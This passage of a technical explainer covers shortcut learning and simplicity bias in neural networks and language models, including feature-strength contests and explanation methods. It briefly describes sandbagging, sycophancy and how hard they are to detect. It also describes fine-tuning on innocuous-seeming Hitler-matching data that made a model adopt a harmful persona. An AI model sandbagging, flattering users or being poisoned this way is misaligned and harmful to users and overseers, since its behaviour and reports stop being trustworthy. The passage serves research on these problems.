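These gains support the mechanism, but the researchers tuned the method for coloured digits using the test environment, and the CelebA version had four settings to tune. Both datasets also contain conflict cases, so the tests do not show that the penalty would help under complete correlation. The penalty would make no difference in the linear classifier above, since w remains a multiple of a + b however small the margin is.

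Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks trained on data with some conflict cases. They proved that as the penalty grows, the network's decision boundary approaches the one it would learn by minimising squared error. That boundary still favours the shortcut, so large margins can strengthen the preference for it but aren't the only cause.

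### Simple solutions may be more common

Another explanation is that networks prefer the features used by more of the weight settings that fit the training data. If far more of these settings use colour than orientation, a search that stops at the first one it reaches will probably end with one that uses colour.

In the linear example, suppose we draw two weights at random and keep them only if they classify the training data correctly. With feature sizes of 3 and 1, about 80% of the pairs we keep follow the larger feature. Gradient descent starting from zero weights follows it every time, so the abundance of such pairs can favour the same feature as training without fully determining the outcome.

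For large networks, the argument relies on *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Scimeca and colleagues use an earlier theoretical result that limits the probability p(f) that randomly chosen weights produce the function f:

p(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is the approximate complexity of f, and a and b are constants. If a is 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the upper limit, so ten more bits reduce it about a thousandfold. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) argues for a similar preference, in which the probability of a function is proportional to 2^(−K(f)), but acknowledges that the training procedure may add other preferences.

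Kolmogorov complexity can't be computed in general, so Scimeca and colleagues instead trained versions of ResNet20 with different numbers of parameters and looked for the smallest one that could learn each DSprites feature with less than 1% training error. Colour needed about 1,200 parameters, scale 4,600 and shape 17,600. Orientation needed more than 273,000, and no network they tried could learn it fully. ResNet20 preferred the features in the same order when all four predicted the label.

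The researchers then trained networks to use less preferred features by showing them every combination of features, labelled according to the chosen one. Plots of the loss against the weights showed a wide, flat region around the colour solution and a narrower, steeper valley around the orientation solution. The researchers also shifted each network's weights by a random amount and retrained it on the completely correlated data. Networks that began near the colour solution still used colour after large shifts, while those that began near the other solutions gradually changed to colour as the shifts grew.

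They also found a curved path through the weights that connected a colour solution to an orientation solution while keeping the training loss close to zero. Networks along most of this path used colour, and only those near the orientation end used orientation.

These measurements are consistent with colour solutions being more common, but they don't measure volume. A network has a huge number of weights, so we can learn little about the whole space from one path or a few distances from one solution. The measurements also order the features slightly differently, with shape before scale in the retraining test but after it in the parameter count. For faces, retraining for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) did not return the shifted networks to a clear preference.

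*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) adds the amount of training data to this account. It treats learning as compression, where the preferred classifier has the smallest total length, counting both its description and the corrections to its answers. Suppose a text reader takes 100 bits to describe and is wrong on 5% of the training examples, while an expression reader takes 1,000 bits and is always right. Correcting the text reader takes about 0.29 bits per example, so the expression reader has the smaller total after about 3,100 examples. Marty and colleagues report that neural networks on a partly synthetic benchmark moved from simple to complex features along the same path as an ideal compressor. Under complete correlation, the text reader needs no corrections, so this account predicts that more data of the same kind would never cause a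 switch.

### Shortcuts and the neural tangent kernel

The *neural tangent kernel* describes how training on one example changes the output for another. Let f(x) be the network's output for input x, and let ∇f(x) be the vector of rates at which that output changes with each weight. The kernel is

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′).

If the kernel K(x, x′) is large, a training step that changes the output for x′ also changes the output for x a lot. In a linear classifier, the kernel is x · x′. In extremely wide networks, the kernel stays almost constant during training, so one can calculate in advance how the network will learn.

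The calculation splits the network's output into patterns called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue λ that determines how fast the network learns it. If training minimises squared error at a learning rate η, the remaining error in a pattern after time t is proportional to e^(−ηλt). If one pattern's eigenvalue is nine times another's, its error will have fallen to 1% of its initial value when the other's has fallen to 60%.

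Lim and colleagues propose that shortcuts are the patterns with the largest eigenvalues. They analysed linear networks on data that form clusters, most of them with matching shortcuts and labels. Let a cluster contain a share π of the examples and have its centre at distance d from the origin, and let σ² be the variance within clusters. If the centres lie in perpendicular directions, the cluster's eigenvalue and its final weight in the classifier are

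eigenvalue = σ² + πd²

final weight = πd/(σ² + πd²).

Suppose one cluster has 95% of the examples and another has 5%, both with d = 1. If there is no variation within the clusters, both final weights are 1, so the smaller cluster has as much influence as the larger one once training is complete. If the variance within each cluster is 1, the final weights are 0.49 for the larger cluster and 0.05 for the smaller, so the larger cluster keeps about ten times the influence however long training continues.

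Hermann and colleagues used the same kernel to study the size of features. With some approximations, they showed that a two-layer nonlinear network relies more on the feature with the larger product αμ, its amplification times its average distance from the boundary between the classes. This product corresponds to the length of a feature's vector in the linear derivation. They also proved that a linear network has no availability bias by their measure, which detects whether rescaling a feature changes the shape of the learned function. The shape can't change in their linear case because there is only one eigenfunction. But the learned function gives a conflict case a score proportional to (α₁μ₁)² − (α₂μ₂)², so the prediction still follows the larger feature, as in the derivation.

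Lim and colleagues define availability for real networks as the alignment between a set of labels and the top eigenfunctions of the kernel. They trained a ResNet-18 and wrote down the rule that its predictions seemed to follow, for example "waterbird only if the bird is a waterbird and the background is water". The labels given by these shortcut rules were more available than the true labels on Waterbirds, CelebA and two datasets of digits. On Waterbirds, the average difference was only 0.015, with a standard deviation of 0.045 across five runs of standard training, but it was much clearer on coloured digits, at 0.098 with a standard deviation of 0.013.

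The availability measure failed when there were several shortcuts. Lim and colleagues made the birds 40% smaller and trained a new network without pretraining. At first it classified every picture as a landbird, because most of them were, so guessing "landbird" was a second shortcut alongside the background. The background ranked below the true label on the availability measure, but the final network followed the background more closely. Lim and colleagues also point out that a feature that is learned faster doesn't always have more influence on the final network. In their formulas, moving a cluster's centre further out always raises its eigenvalue, and so its learning speed, but beyond a certain distance it lowers the cluster's final weight.

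When the text and the expression are completely correlated, their labels are identical on every training example, so both features have the same availability by this measure. To compare them, a researcher would have to calculate the kernel on data that include conflict cases.

### Simplicity depends on the network

All these accounts treat some features as easier than others, but which features are easy can vary between networks. The parameter counts for DSprites, for instance, measure how simple each feature is for a ResNet20.

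One influence is the activation function, which each unit in a network applies to its weighted input. The most common one, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative numbers with zero. *Neural Redshift* (2024) examines untrained networks with random weights. Those with ReLU almost always computed simple functions, whatever their depth or the size of their weights. With other activation functions, such as sine, deeper networks and larger weights gave more complex functions.

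The same paper tests whether this affects feature choice. Each image had a handwritten digit next to a coloured band, and both indicated the number that the network had to predict. The researchers multiplied the input to each activation function by a constant. With a small constant, networks relied on the colour. With a medium one, they learned the digit more easily, and with larger constants their accuracy on the digit fell again. The best setting was therefore one that suited the digit, rather than the most complex one.

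In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) let an algorithm design the activation function. They used digit-and-photograph images like those of Shah and colleagues, and a standard ReLU network again relied only on the digit. The researchers then repeatedly trained new networks and adjusted the activation function to improve accuracy on images where only the photograph matched the label. Networks with the resulting function relied much more on the photograph, even though both features still predicted the label in their own training images. But designing the function required data that separated the two features, and after enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on the digit.

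Teney and colleagues conclude that the preference for simplicity comes from the architecture and is not an unavoidable effect of gradient descent. The return to the digit shows that the course of training also matters. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) provides further evidence. Yunis trained networks in successive rounds with a modified form of gradient descent, and the networks from later rounds contained more information about the photograph.

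Pretraining can reverse a preference. Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 to distinguish cats from dogs on pictures in which 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. A network that started from random weights depended on the colour shortcut, while one already trained on ImageNet, which includes many cats and dogs, relied more on the animal. Both networks learned the task from the same pictures, so a ranking of features based on those pictures alone could not have predicted both results.

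### How the accounts differ

The accounts often predict that a network will prefer the same feature, because a large feature is often also quick to learn and simple to compute. But each account makes at least one prediction that does not follow from the others.

| Account | Distinctive prediction | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Enlarging a feature can make it win, even if it becomes no simpler or more predictive. | Hermann and colleagues confirmed this with circles and squares. |
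| Gradient starvation | Preventing large margins helps the network use the weaker feature. | The penalty of Pezeshki and colleagues helped on two datasets with incomplete correlation. It does not help the linear classifier under complete correlation. |
| Abundance of simple solutions | Random weights that happen to fit the data show the same preference as trained networks. | Scimeca and colleagues have indirect evidence from paths and retraining. |
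| Compression | More data moves a network to a more complex feature, but only if the correlation is incomplete. | Marty and colleagues observed such moves on a partly synthetic benchmark. |
| Neural tangent kernel | The network's gradients reveal which labels it will learn fastest, including any effect of pretraining. | Lim and colleagues confirmed this for cats and dogs, but their measure misjudged the final preference for small birds. |

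Two experiments separate size from complexity particularly well. When Hermann and colleagues amplified a feature, both features were still equally simple functions of the input, so complexity cannot explain why the network preferred the amplified one. In the experiment with digits and coloured bands, the images stayed the same and only the constant inside the network changed, so the size of the features in the input cannot explain why the preference shifted.

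## Which features win in language models?

A language model has read a lot of text before it is trained to classify. It may therefore have preferences that the new training data can't explain, like the pretrained network that relied on whether the animal was a cat or a dog rather than on its colour. In 2026, researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, measured these preferences by making text features compete in pairs. The earlier example of Spanish code and English prose comes from their study.

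### A contest between two features

Each contest uses a two-by-two grid, like the one for expressions and words. In the contest between language and code, the four cells are Spanish code, English prose, Spanish prose and English code. The researchers trained a classifier to answer X for Spanish code and Y for English prose, then tested it on the other two cells. A classifier that relies on language answers X for Spanish prose and Y for English code, while one that relies on whether the text is code gives the opposite answers.

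The researchers ran such contests with 37 features, each with two values. Some concern the surface of the text, such as whether it is full of numbers or negations. Others concern style (formal or casual, confident or hedged), structure (a story or an explanation) and content (true or false claims, harmful or harmless advice). The rest are changes that a short program can make to any passage, such as adding a random string, the word "walnut" or an emoji, capitalizing every letter, or converting the text to leetspeak, which replaces letters with digits (4 for a, 3 for e).

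Thirty-seven features form 666 pairs, and the researchers could build a complete grid for 663 of them. They ran each of these pairs in both directions, for a total of 1,326 contests. For language and code, the reverse direction trains on English code and Spanish prose, and tests on English prose and Spanish code, which were the training cells in the first direction.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, wrote most of the passages with a prescribed value for each of the two features. Both classes drew on the same list of topics, so the topic could not predict the label. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, checked each feature separately. The researchers matched passage lengths in the test cells but not in the training cells. Length could therefore have become a third predictive feature, but it predicted the winner of a contest barely better than chance (0.53, where chance is 0.5).

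The main experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model with 1.7 billion parameters, and compared three ways of building a classifier from it:

- *Fine-tuning* continues the model's training, adjusting all its weights until it answers X or Y correctly after reading a passage.
- A *mean-pooled probe* is a linear probe on the unchanged model's activations, averaged over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the passage.
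- A *decision-token probe* is also linear, but it uses only the activations at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer.

### One number per feature

The researchers measured the outcome of a contest in log-odds. If a classifier gives an answer probability p, its log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)) nats. This is 0 at a probability of 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 3.9 at 98%.

Suppose a classifier gives Spanish prose a 98% probability of label X, and English code a 90% probability of label Y. Both predictions follow the language. Their log-odds are 3.9 and 2.2, so the average margin in favour of language is about 3 nats. A negative average would mean the classifier relied more on whether the text was code or prose.

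Let D(A, B) be this average margin when feature A competes with feature B. The researchers found that they could give each feature a single number s, its *feature strength*, such that

D(A, B) ≈ s(A) − s(B).

Elo ratings in chess work similarly, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. Only differences matter, so adding the same constant to every strength doesn't change the predictions.

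The rule implies that features have a fixed order and that the margins between them add up. If A beats B by 4 nats and B beats C by 3, then A should beat C by 7. Real margins don't add up exactly, so the researchers chose the strengths that gave the smallest total squared error. To test the rule, they left out one pair at a time, calculated the strengths from the other pairs, and predicted the result of the missing one.

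| | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in margins that the rule explains (R²) | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| Winners that the rule predicts correctly | 92.4% | 96.5% |
| Cases where A beats C, given that A beats B and B beats C | 98.4% | 99.7% |

The figure in the last row would be 50% if the contests were decided at random. The features therefore have a nearly consistent order, and the strengths predict winners better than they predict margins. The strengths leave about a quarter of the variation in the fine-tuning margins unexplained.

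This test removed only one pair at a time, so both features had already competed in dozens of other contests. It doesn't show that the strength of a feature that has never competed can be predicted. A feature's size in the activations predicts its strength well for probes but less well for fine-tuning. The rank correlation between size and fine-tuning strength was 0.63 when the researchers averaged the activations over the passage, and 0.85 when they used the last token of the prompt. They suspect that a fine-tuned model can pick out a brief cue, such as a single planted string, which hardly changes the average over a passage.

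### Strong and weak features

Leetspeak and the passage's language were among the strongest features, and both are visible in almost every word. The weakest included lying, harmfulness, AI self-reference (whether the writer mentions being an AI) and sycophancy, which here means going along with a user's false claim.

The weak features are ones that developers particularly want to detect. The researchers describe a developer who wants a classifier for sycophancy but only has examples from conversations with users seeking validation. The classifier may learn to recognise those users and miss sycophancy towards anyone else. They describe a similar risk for sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. If the developer has to produce the examples artificially, the classifier may learn to recognise the method used to produce them.

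Simplicity bias could explain part of this ranking. A model can recognise Spanish from a few common words, but to recognise a lie it has to compare a claim with what it knows. The researchers did not measure how complicated each feature was, though, so they have no equivalent of the parameter counts that Scimeca and colleagues obtained for colour and shape.

The ranking also depended on which layer of the model a probe used. Language was strong in the early layers and strongest near the end, but fell sharply in the middle. The feature for whether a passage argued for a position showed the opposite pattern. The researchers take this as a sign that the middle layers represent more abstract properties. Lying, sycophancy and AI self-reference stayed near the bottom in every layer, so choosing a different layer would not have helped a probe for them.

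Larger models may do somewhat better. Fine-tuning gave all the safety-related features more strength in Qwen3.6-27B than in the small model, which has about a sixteenth as many parameters. The improvement was large for harmfulness and modest for the others, which mostly remained weak.

### How far the ranking carries over

The researchers repeated 100 of the contests on four other models: two larger Qwen3 models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B. The rank correlation with the original ranking was 0.98 or 0.99 for all four models with probes, and ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 with fine-tuning. These models differ in size and training text, so the ranking is not specific to one small model.

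Probes and fine-tuning agreed less with each other, with a rank correlation of 0.63 across the 37 features. The correlation was 0.87 in an earlier version of the study with 21 features. The two methods differ most on the planted marks and safety-related features that the researchers added later. A developer who tests a probe therefore learns fairly little about which feature a fine-tuned model would use, especially for the features that matter most to safety.

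The researchers also checked whether the form of the task mattered. When they put the passage and question into a chat format, the winner was the same in 91 of 100 pairs. Changing the labels from X and Y to other letters, or to "yes" and "no", also made little difference.

The researchers then replaced the labels with behaviour. For example, they trained a model to respond cheerfully to one class of passages and gloomily to the other, and used the test cells to see which feature determined its tone. They scored agreement with the original classifier from −1 to 1, where 1 means that the behaviour always followed the feature that had won in the classifier. The average was 0.81 with ordinary fine-tuning and 0.80 with *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Agreement was 0.83 when the behaviour was refusing a request,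 0.60 for expressing caution and 0.56 for disclosure.

Reward models showed the same ranking. A reward model scores responses, and developers use the scores to train another model. When better responses in the training data also had a particular style, the reward model learned to reward the styles that won labelling contests. Any language model trained on its scores could then pick up the style too. The comparisons of behaviour used pairs whose strengths clearly differed, so they provide little evidence about close contests.

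### Where the rule breaks down

Reversing the correlation between two features did not change which one won in most cases, as expected if a feature's strength doesn't depend on which of its values goes with which value of the other. But a model fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned the mood, while a model fine-tuned to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned the confidence. Reversal also changed the winner when sycophancy competed with hedging or with remarks in parentheses.

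The linear derivation helps explain why this happened almost only with fine-tuning. In that derivation, the lengths of the two features' vectors determine which feature wins. Reversing the correlation flips one vector but doesn't change its length, so the classifier follows the same feature in both directions. The researchers found that reversals were more common when the two features were correlated in the model's activations, but could not work out what caused the reversals.

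Fine-tuning was unstable when two features had similar strengths. About 40% of these runs produced a model that gave the same answer to nearly every passage. Retraining on the same data also sometimes changed which feature the model followed, as in the two-weight classifier, where the initial weights decided the outcome.

These failed runs also make the average margin harder to interpret. A model that always answers X ignores both features, but its answer matches the language feature on Spanish prose and the code feature on English code. The two log-odds therefore have opposite signs, and their average is close to zero. A model that gives both features equal weight can also have an average near zero, and only the separate results for each cell can distinguish the two cases.

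The pairwise strengths are also less reliable when many features compete. In a test with six correlated features and six classes, the rankings from probes and fine-tuning agreed less, by an amount that depended on the layer. Real datasets usually contain more than two correlated features, which seriously limits the use of pairwise strengths to predict what a model will learn from real data.

The person who wrote up the study thinks at least one of its conclusions is probably wrong, but gives the overall account about an 80% chance of being correct. AI systems carried out most of the experiments. The human researchers checked the designs and some of the passages, but did not review the code in detail. They worry most about how the passages were generated. The many robustness checks can't settle that concern, because a flaw in the passages could affect the checks in the same way as the main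 results.

### Earlier tests with ambiguous examples

*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) used ambiguous training data to study which features language models prefer. In each of its 20 classification tasks, a grammatical feature and a surface feature predicted the label equally well. In one task, the label could depend on whether the main verb ended in "-ing" or on whether the sentence contained the word "the".

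They trained versions of the language model RoBERTa on between one million and one billion words, then fine-tuned them on these tasks. Even the versions trained on little text could represent the grammatical features, but only those trained on far more text began to prefer them. The publicly available RoBERTa, which was trained on about 30 billion words, used the grammatical features fairly regularly. A model can therefore learn to represent a feature long before it tends to rely on it.

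The 2026 ranking suggests that this development has limits. Qwen3-1.7B was trained on far more text than RoBERTa, yet leetspeak is still among its strongest features and lying among its weakest. However, the two sets of features are too different to compare directly, since recognising an "-ing" verb in the right place requires grammar and recognising a lie requires knowledge of the world.

A language model can also learn a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. This is called in-context learning. Suppose a prompt contains four film reviews. The two labelled 1 are positive and end with an exclamation mark, and the two labelled 0 are negative and end with a full stop. The prompt doesn't show whether a fifth review should be labelled by its sentiment or its punctuation.

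Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 models ambiguous prompts of this kind in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. The models had clear preferences, and strongly favoured sentiment over shallow features such as punctuation. Models that preferred the simplest visible cue would have done the opposite. Sentiment is more complicated than a text's last character, but language models have had a lot of practice recognising it, and people often ask them to identify it.

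The Redwood researchers also tried in-context learning with 32 of their pairs. The resulting ranking correlated with the fine-tuning ranking at about 0.63, but the margins were about six times smaller, and Qwen3-1.7B could barely do the task. This is weak evidence about prompts, and a larger model might rank the features differently.

### Spurious features in post-training

Developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it further on examples of good responses, which is called post-training. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) compared three post-training methods when the examples contain spurious features. In *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), the model learns to reproduce good responses. DPO, described above, uses pairs of preferred and rejected responses. *Kahneman-Tversky optimisation*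 (KTO) also uses good and bad responses, but doesn't need them in pairs.

The researchers made nine datasets, each with its own spurious pattern, in versions where 10% or 90% of the examples showed the pattern. In one dataset of questions about documents, only the preferred answers contained a date. Other datasets restricted the range of correct answers, for example to numbers from 1 to 5. The researchers trained three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, on every version with every method, which gave 162 models. They tested them on a wider range of questions. The table gives the three models' average accuracy in per cent for five of the nine patterns. The first number in each cell is for 10% spurious examples and the second is for 90%.

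| Task and pattern in the preferred answers | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: contain certain words | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Arithmetic: lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Document questions: contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Document questions: come from the last 70% of the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
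| Document questions: always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

DPO and KTO did better on arithmetic, and SFT usually did better on questions about documents. Shuieh and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every task. But most of the gaps between methods were already present with 10% spurious examples, so they may have little to do with spurious features. Comparing accuracy at 10% and 90% shows the effect of the spurious pattern more clearly. Adding a word or a date to more of the preferred answers changed accuracy by less than three percentage points with every method. The largest drop in accuracy was with SFT when most of the training answers were "no answer", which a model can learn to repeat.

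DPO changed little in any row, but this may be because it altered the models less in general, not because it resists spurious features. SFT made three passes through the data, while DPO made one, and SFT's learning rate was almost seven times as high. A comparison with the models' accuracy before training would help to settle this, but the published results don't include one.

The study also measured a different outcome than the Redwood contests did. An answer with an unnecessary date can still be correct, so a model could learn to add dates without losing accuracy. The small changes in the first and third rows therefore don't show that the models ignored the spurious feature. They also don't conflict with the finding that DPO and ordinary fine-tuning choose the same features, because that finding comes from test cases where the two features imply different behaviour.

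Spurious features also arise in post-training without anyone planting them. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes how developers assemble the data from separate collections, each meant to teach a particular behaviour. Incidental features of a collection then correlate with the behaviour it teaches, and the model can learn to respond to them. For example, when a user asks Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 5+8=13, it says this is wrong and then gives the same equation as the correction. The model can do the sum, but something about the question triggers a tendency to contradict the user.

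Grammar can have a similar effect. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* examines sequences of parts of speech that occur often in training data. If most questions about one subject share a grammatical pattern, the pattern predicts the subject as well as the words' meanings do. Models learned such associations and sometimes followed the pattern instead of the prompt's meaning.

### Weird generalisation

Training examples can also leave open how widely a behaviour should apply. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, Betley, Cocola and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model to give outdated names for bird species. The training answers fit both a narrow rule, to use old names for birds, and a broad one, to answer as if it were the 19th century. On questions about other topics, where the two rules differ, the model sometimes followed the broad rule. For example, it named the electrical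 telegraph as a major recent invention.

The compression account may explain why a model would learn such a broad rule instead of one about birds. The narrow rule requires the model to store an old name for each species and to limit the old usage to birds. The broad rule can reuse what the model has already learned about the 19th century, including the bird names used then, so it may need a smaller change to the model. The experiment does not test this explanation. Also, a model that follows the broad rule only some of the time has not fully adopted either rule.

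Feature strength would be hard to apply here, because a researcher has to name both candidate features before testing one against the other. The designer of a dataset about birds would probably not think of "it is the 19th century" as a candidate.

The same effect can make harmless-looking data dangerous. Betley and colleagues wrote 90 questions and answers that matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as a liking for Wagner's music. No single answer was harmful or identified Hitler, so someone checking the examples one at a time would have found no reason to remove any of them. But a model fine-tuned on all of them took on Hitler's persona and gave harmful answers to unrelated questions.

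## How can one find out which feature a trained model uses?

The experiments on competing text features worked because the researchers had identified both features in advance and could write passages in which the two predicted different labels. Someone who is given a trained model may suspect only one feature, or none. Several methods can help, but they mostly produce candidates, which an investigator then has to confirm by editing inputs.

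### Recombining known features

If changing only one feature of an input changes the model's answer, then the answer depends on that feature. Conflict tests and the unbiased accuracy of Scimeca and colleagues rest on this reasoning. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, apply it to a single suspected cue, such as a hospital tag that appears on the X-rays of only one class. They take untagged pictures that the model assigns to other classes, paste in the tag, and measure the share that the model now assigns to the tag's class. They count a model as relying on the tag if this share is above 0.85, and as normal if it is below 0.1.

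A conflict test can't separate features that the investigator changes together. Suppose a classifier labels every smiling face marked SAD as 0 (sad). It clearly follows the text, but it might respond only to the number of letters, since HAPPY has five and SAD has three. To find out, the investigator would have to think of this possibility and try a longer sad word, such as GLOOMY.

Deleting a feature to test whether a model uses it can also mislead. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson trained networks on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a second picture. Blacking out the digit may not stop a network from using that part of the image. A 1 has fewer white pixels than a 0, so the network may treat the black area as a 1 and base its answer on that.

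A single score can also be misleading about what a network does. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on Waterbirds pictures in which bird and background were completely correlated. Scored by the bird, its accuracy in the worst group was 38.4%. In a reversed version of the task, where the background was the intended concept, worst-group accuracy was 36.1%. Both tasks have the same training labels, so the two figures should describe much the same network. In a conflict case, an answer that is wrong about the bird is right about the background. The network therefore followed the bird in about 38% of one kind of conflict case and about 64% of the other, so it gave both kinds the same label more than 60% of the time. This behavior is closer to that of the classifier that outputs 1 for *either* a smile or the word HAPPY, or the one that requires both, than to that of a classifier that uses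 only the bird or only the background.

### Heat maps

An investigator who has no particular feature in mind can start by finding which parts of an input affected the answer. A heat map shows each pixel's contribution as a colour. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, calculates a coarse map from the later layers of a convolutional network. Another method, *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), works backwards from the output score. It divides each unit's share of the score among the units that feed into it, in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a unit has a share of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1 to its activation, they receive 4 and 2. The shares in each layer, including the pixels, add up to the output score.

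*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to two classifiers for PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network and the other used an older technique called Fisher vectors. Both were accurate on categories such as horses. The neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source, a pattern nobody had noticed in the dataset before.

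The researchers then confirmed the suspicion by editing pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for a horse but barely changed the neural network's output. When they pasted a tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from car to horse.

People can't study thousands of heat maps one at a time, so Lapuschkin and colleagues developed *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy) to sort them:

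1. Compute a heat map for every picture in a class.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Group similar maps with a clustering algorithm.
4. Check how clearly the groups separate, and show the distinct ones to a person.

The Fisher vector classifier's maps for horses fell into four groups. One highlighted horses and riders, one highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and two highlighted source tags, one in portrait pictures and the other in landscape pictures. SpRAy also exposed a shortcut in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected its maps by hand. The network needed square inputs, so they had padded the edges of the photographs. In aeroplane photographs, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network used it to recognise aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

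### When heat maps fail

A heat map shows which pixels mattered, but not which property of those pixels. The colour and shape of a red square occupy the same pixels, so a map that highlights the square can't show which of the two the network used.

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether such explanations reveal a cue that the investigator doesn't know about. They used X-rays of hands, X-rays of knees and photographs of dogs, and gave the pictures in one class a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. The resulting networks relied on the added cue, and the researchers compared them with normal networks. They tested four gradient-based heat-map methods, but not Grad-CAM or LRP.

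They first compared each heat map with an ideal map that highlighted only the cue. Their similarity score is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. They treat scores from 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and those above 0.75 as high. The table gives the average similarity for pictures that contained the tag.

| Method | Hands: network relies on tag | Hands: network ignores tag | Dogs: network relies on tag | Dogs: network ignores tag |
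|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, but often also when the network ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map was even closer to the ideal one for the network that ignored the tag. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it. With the blurred background, all four methods did poorly at showing that a network relied on the blur, even when the researchers knew what to look for.

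To imitate an investigator who has never seen the tag, Adebayo and colleagues compared the two networks' maps on pictures without it. They conclude that the maps gave no reliable warning. There is some room for doubt, because the two networks' maps did differ. For three of the four methods, their similarity was between 0.32 and 0.42, which is weak on the researchers' own scale. But an investigator usually has no normal network for comparison, and a map of a picture without the tag can't highlight the tag.

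The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier. For a classifier that relied on a spurious cue, participants who saw only its predictions gave a median rating of 4. Those who saw an explanation but had no warning about spurious cues gave a median of 3, whether the explanation was a heat map, a list of influential training examples, or TCAV, which measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user must define in advance. The explanations made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. Among participants who had been warned, only those who saw TCAV explanations rejected it, with a median rating of 2.

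*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare explanation methods when the spurious cue is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. The horse photographs support this for one kind of cue, a visible tag that is always in a corner. The source tag was present in about a fifth of the horse pictures, so it appeared in many of the maps the researchers examined. A cue that is rare, spread across the picture or absent from the inspected examples would be much harder to find this way.

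### Readable features and used features

A feature that a probe can read from a network's activations may not affect the network's answer. Suppose a network's last hidden layer contains two numbers, s for the smile and t for the text, and the output score is 0·s + 1·t. A probe could recover the smile perfectly from s, even though s doesn't affect the score.

Kirichenko and colleagues found something similar in real networks. They trained versions of ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, varying how strongly bird and background were correlated, then tested them on ordinary pictures and on pictures of birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

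| Training pictures in which bird and background match | Ordinary test pictures | Birds on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 95% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 100% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

The network trained on images in which the background was completely correlated with the type of bird did badly when the background was misleading. But on images without a background, it distinguished the birds almost as well as the network trained on balanced data.

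The researchers then took a network that had gone through standard training, froze everything below the last layer, and fitted a new last layer to a small set with equal numbers from every combination of label and spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds, and from 46.9% to 88.3% for hair colour on CelebA. Since the layers below had not changed, they must already have contained enough information about the bird or the hair. The original last layer had given too much weight to the background or the person's gender.

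These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, so their information about birds may have come from there. To rule this out, Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from random weights on images with a 0 or 1 in the upper half and a 7 or 9, a coat or dress, or a car or truck in the lower half. When both halves perfectly predicted the label in training, the networks relied on the upper digit and had a worst-group accuracy of 0%. A new last layer could still recover the lower digit with 99% accuracy.

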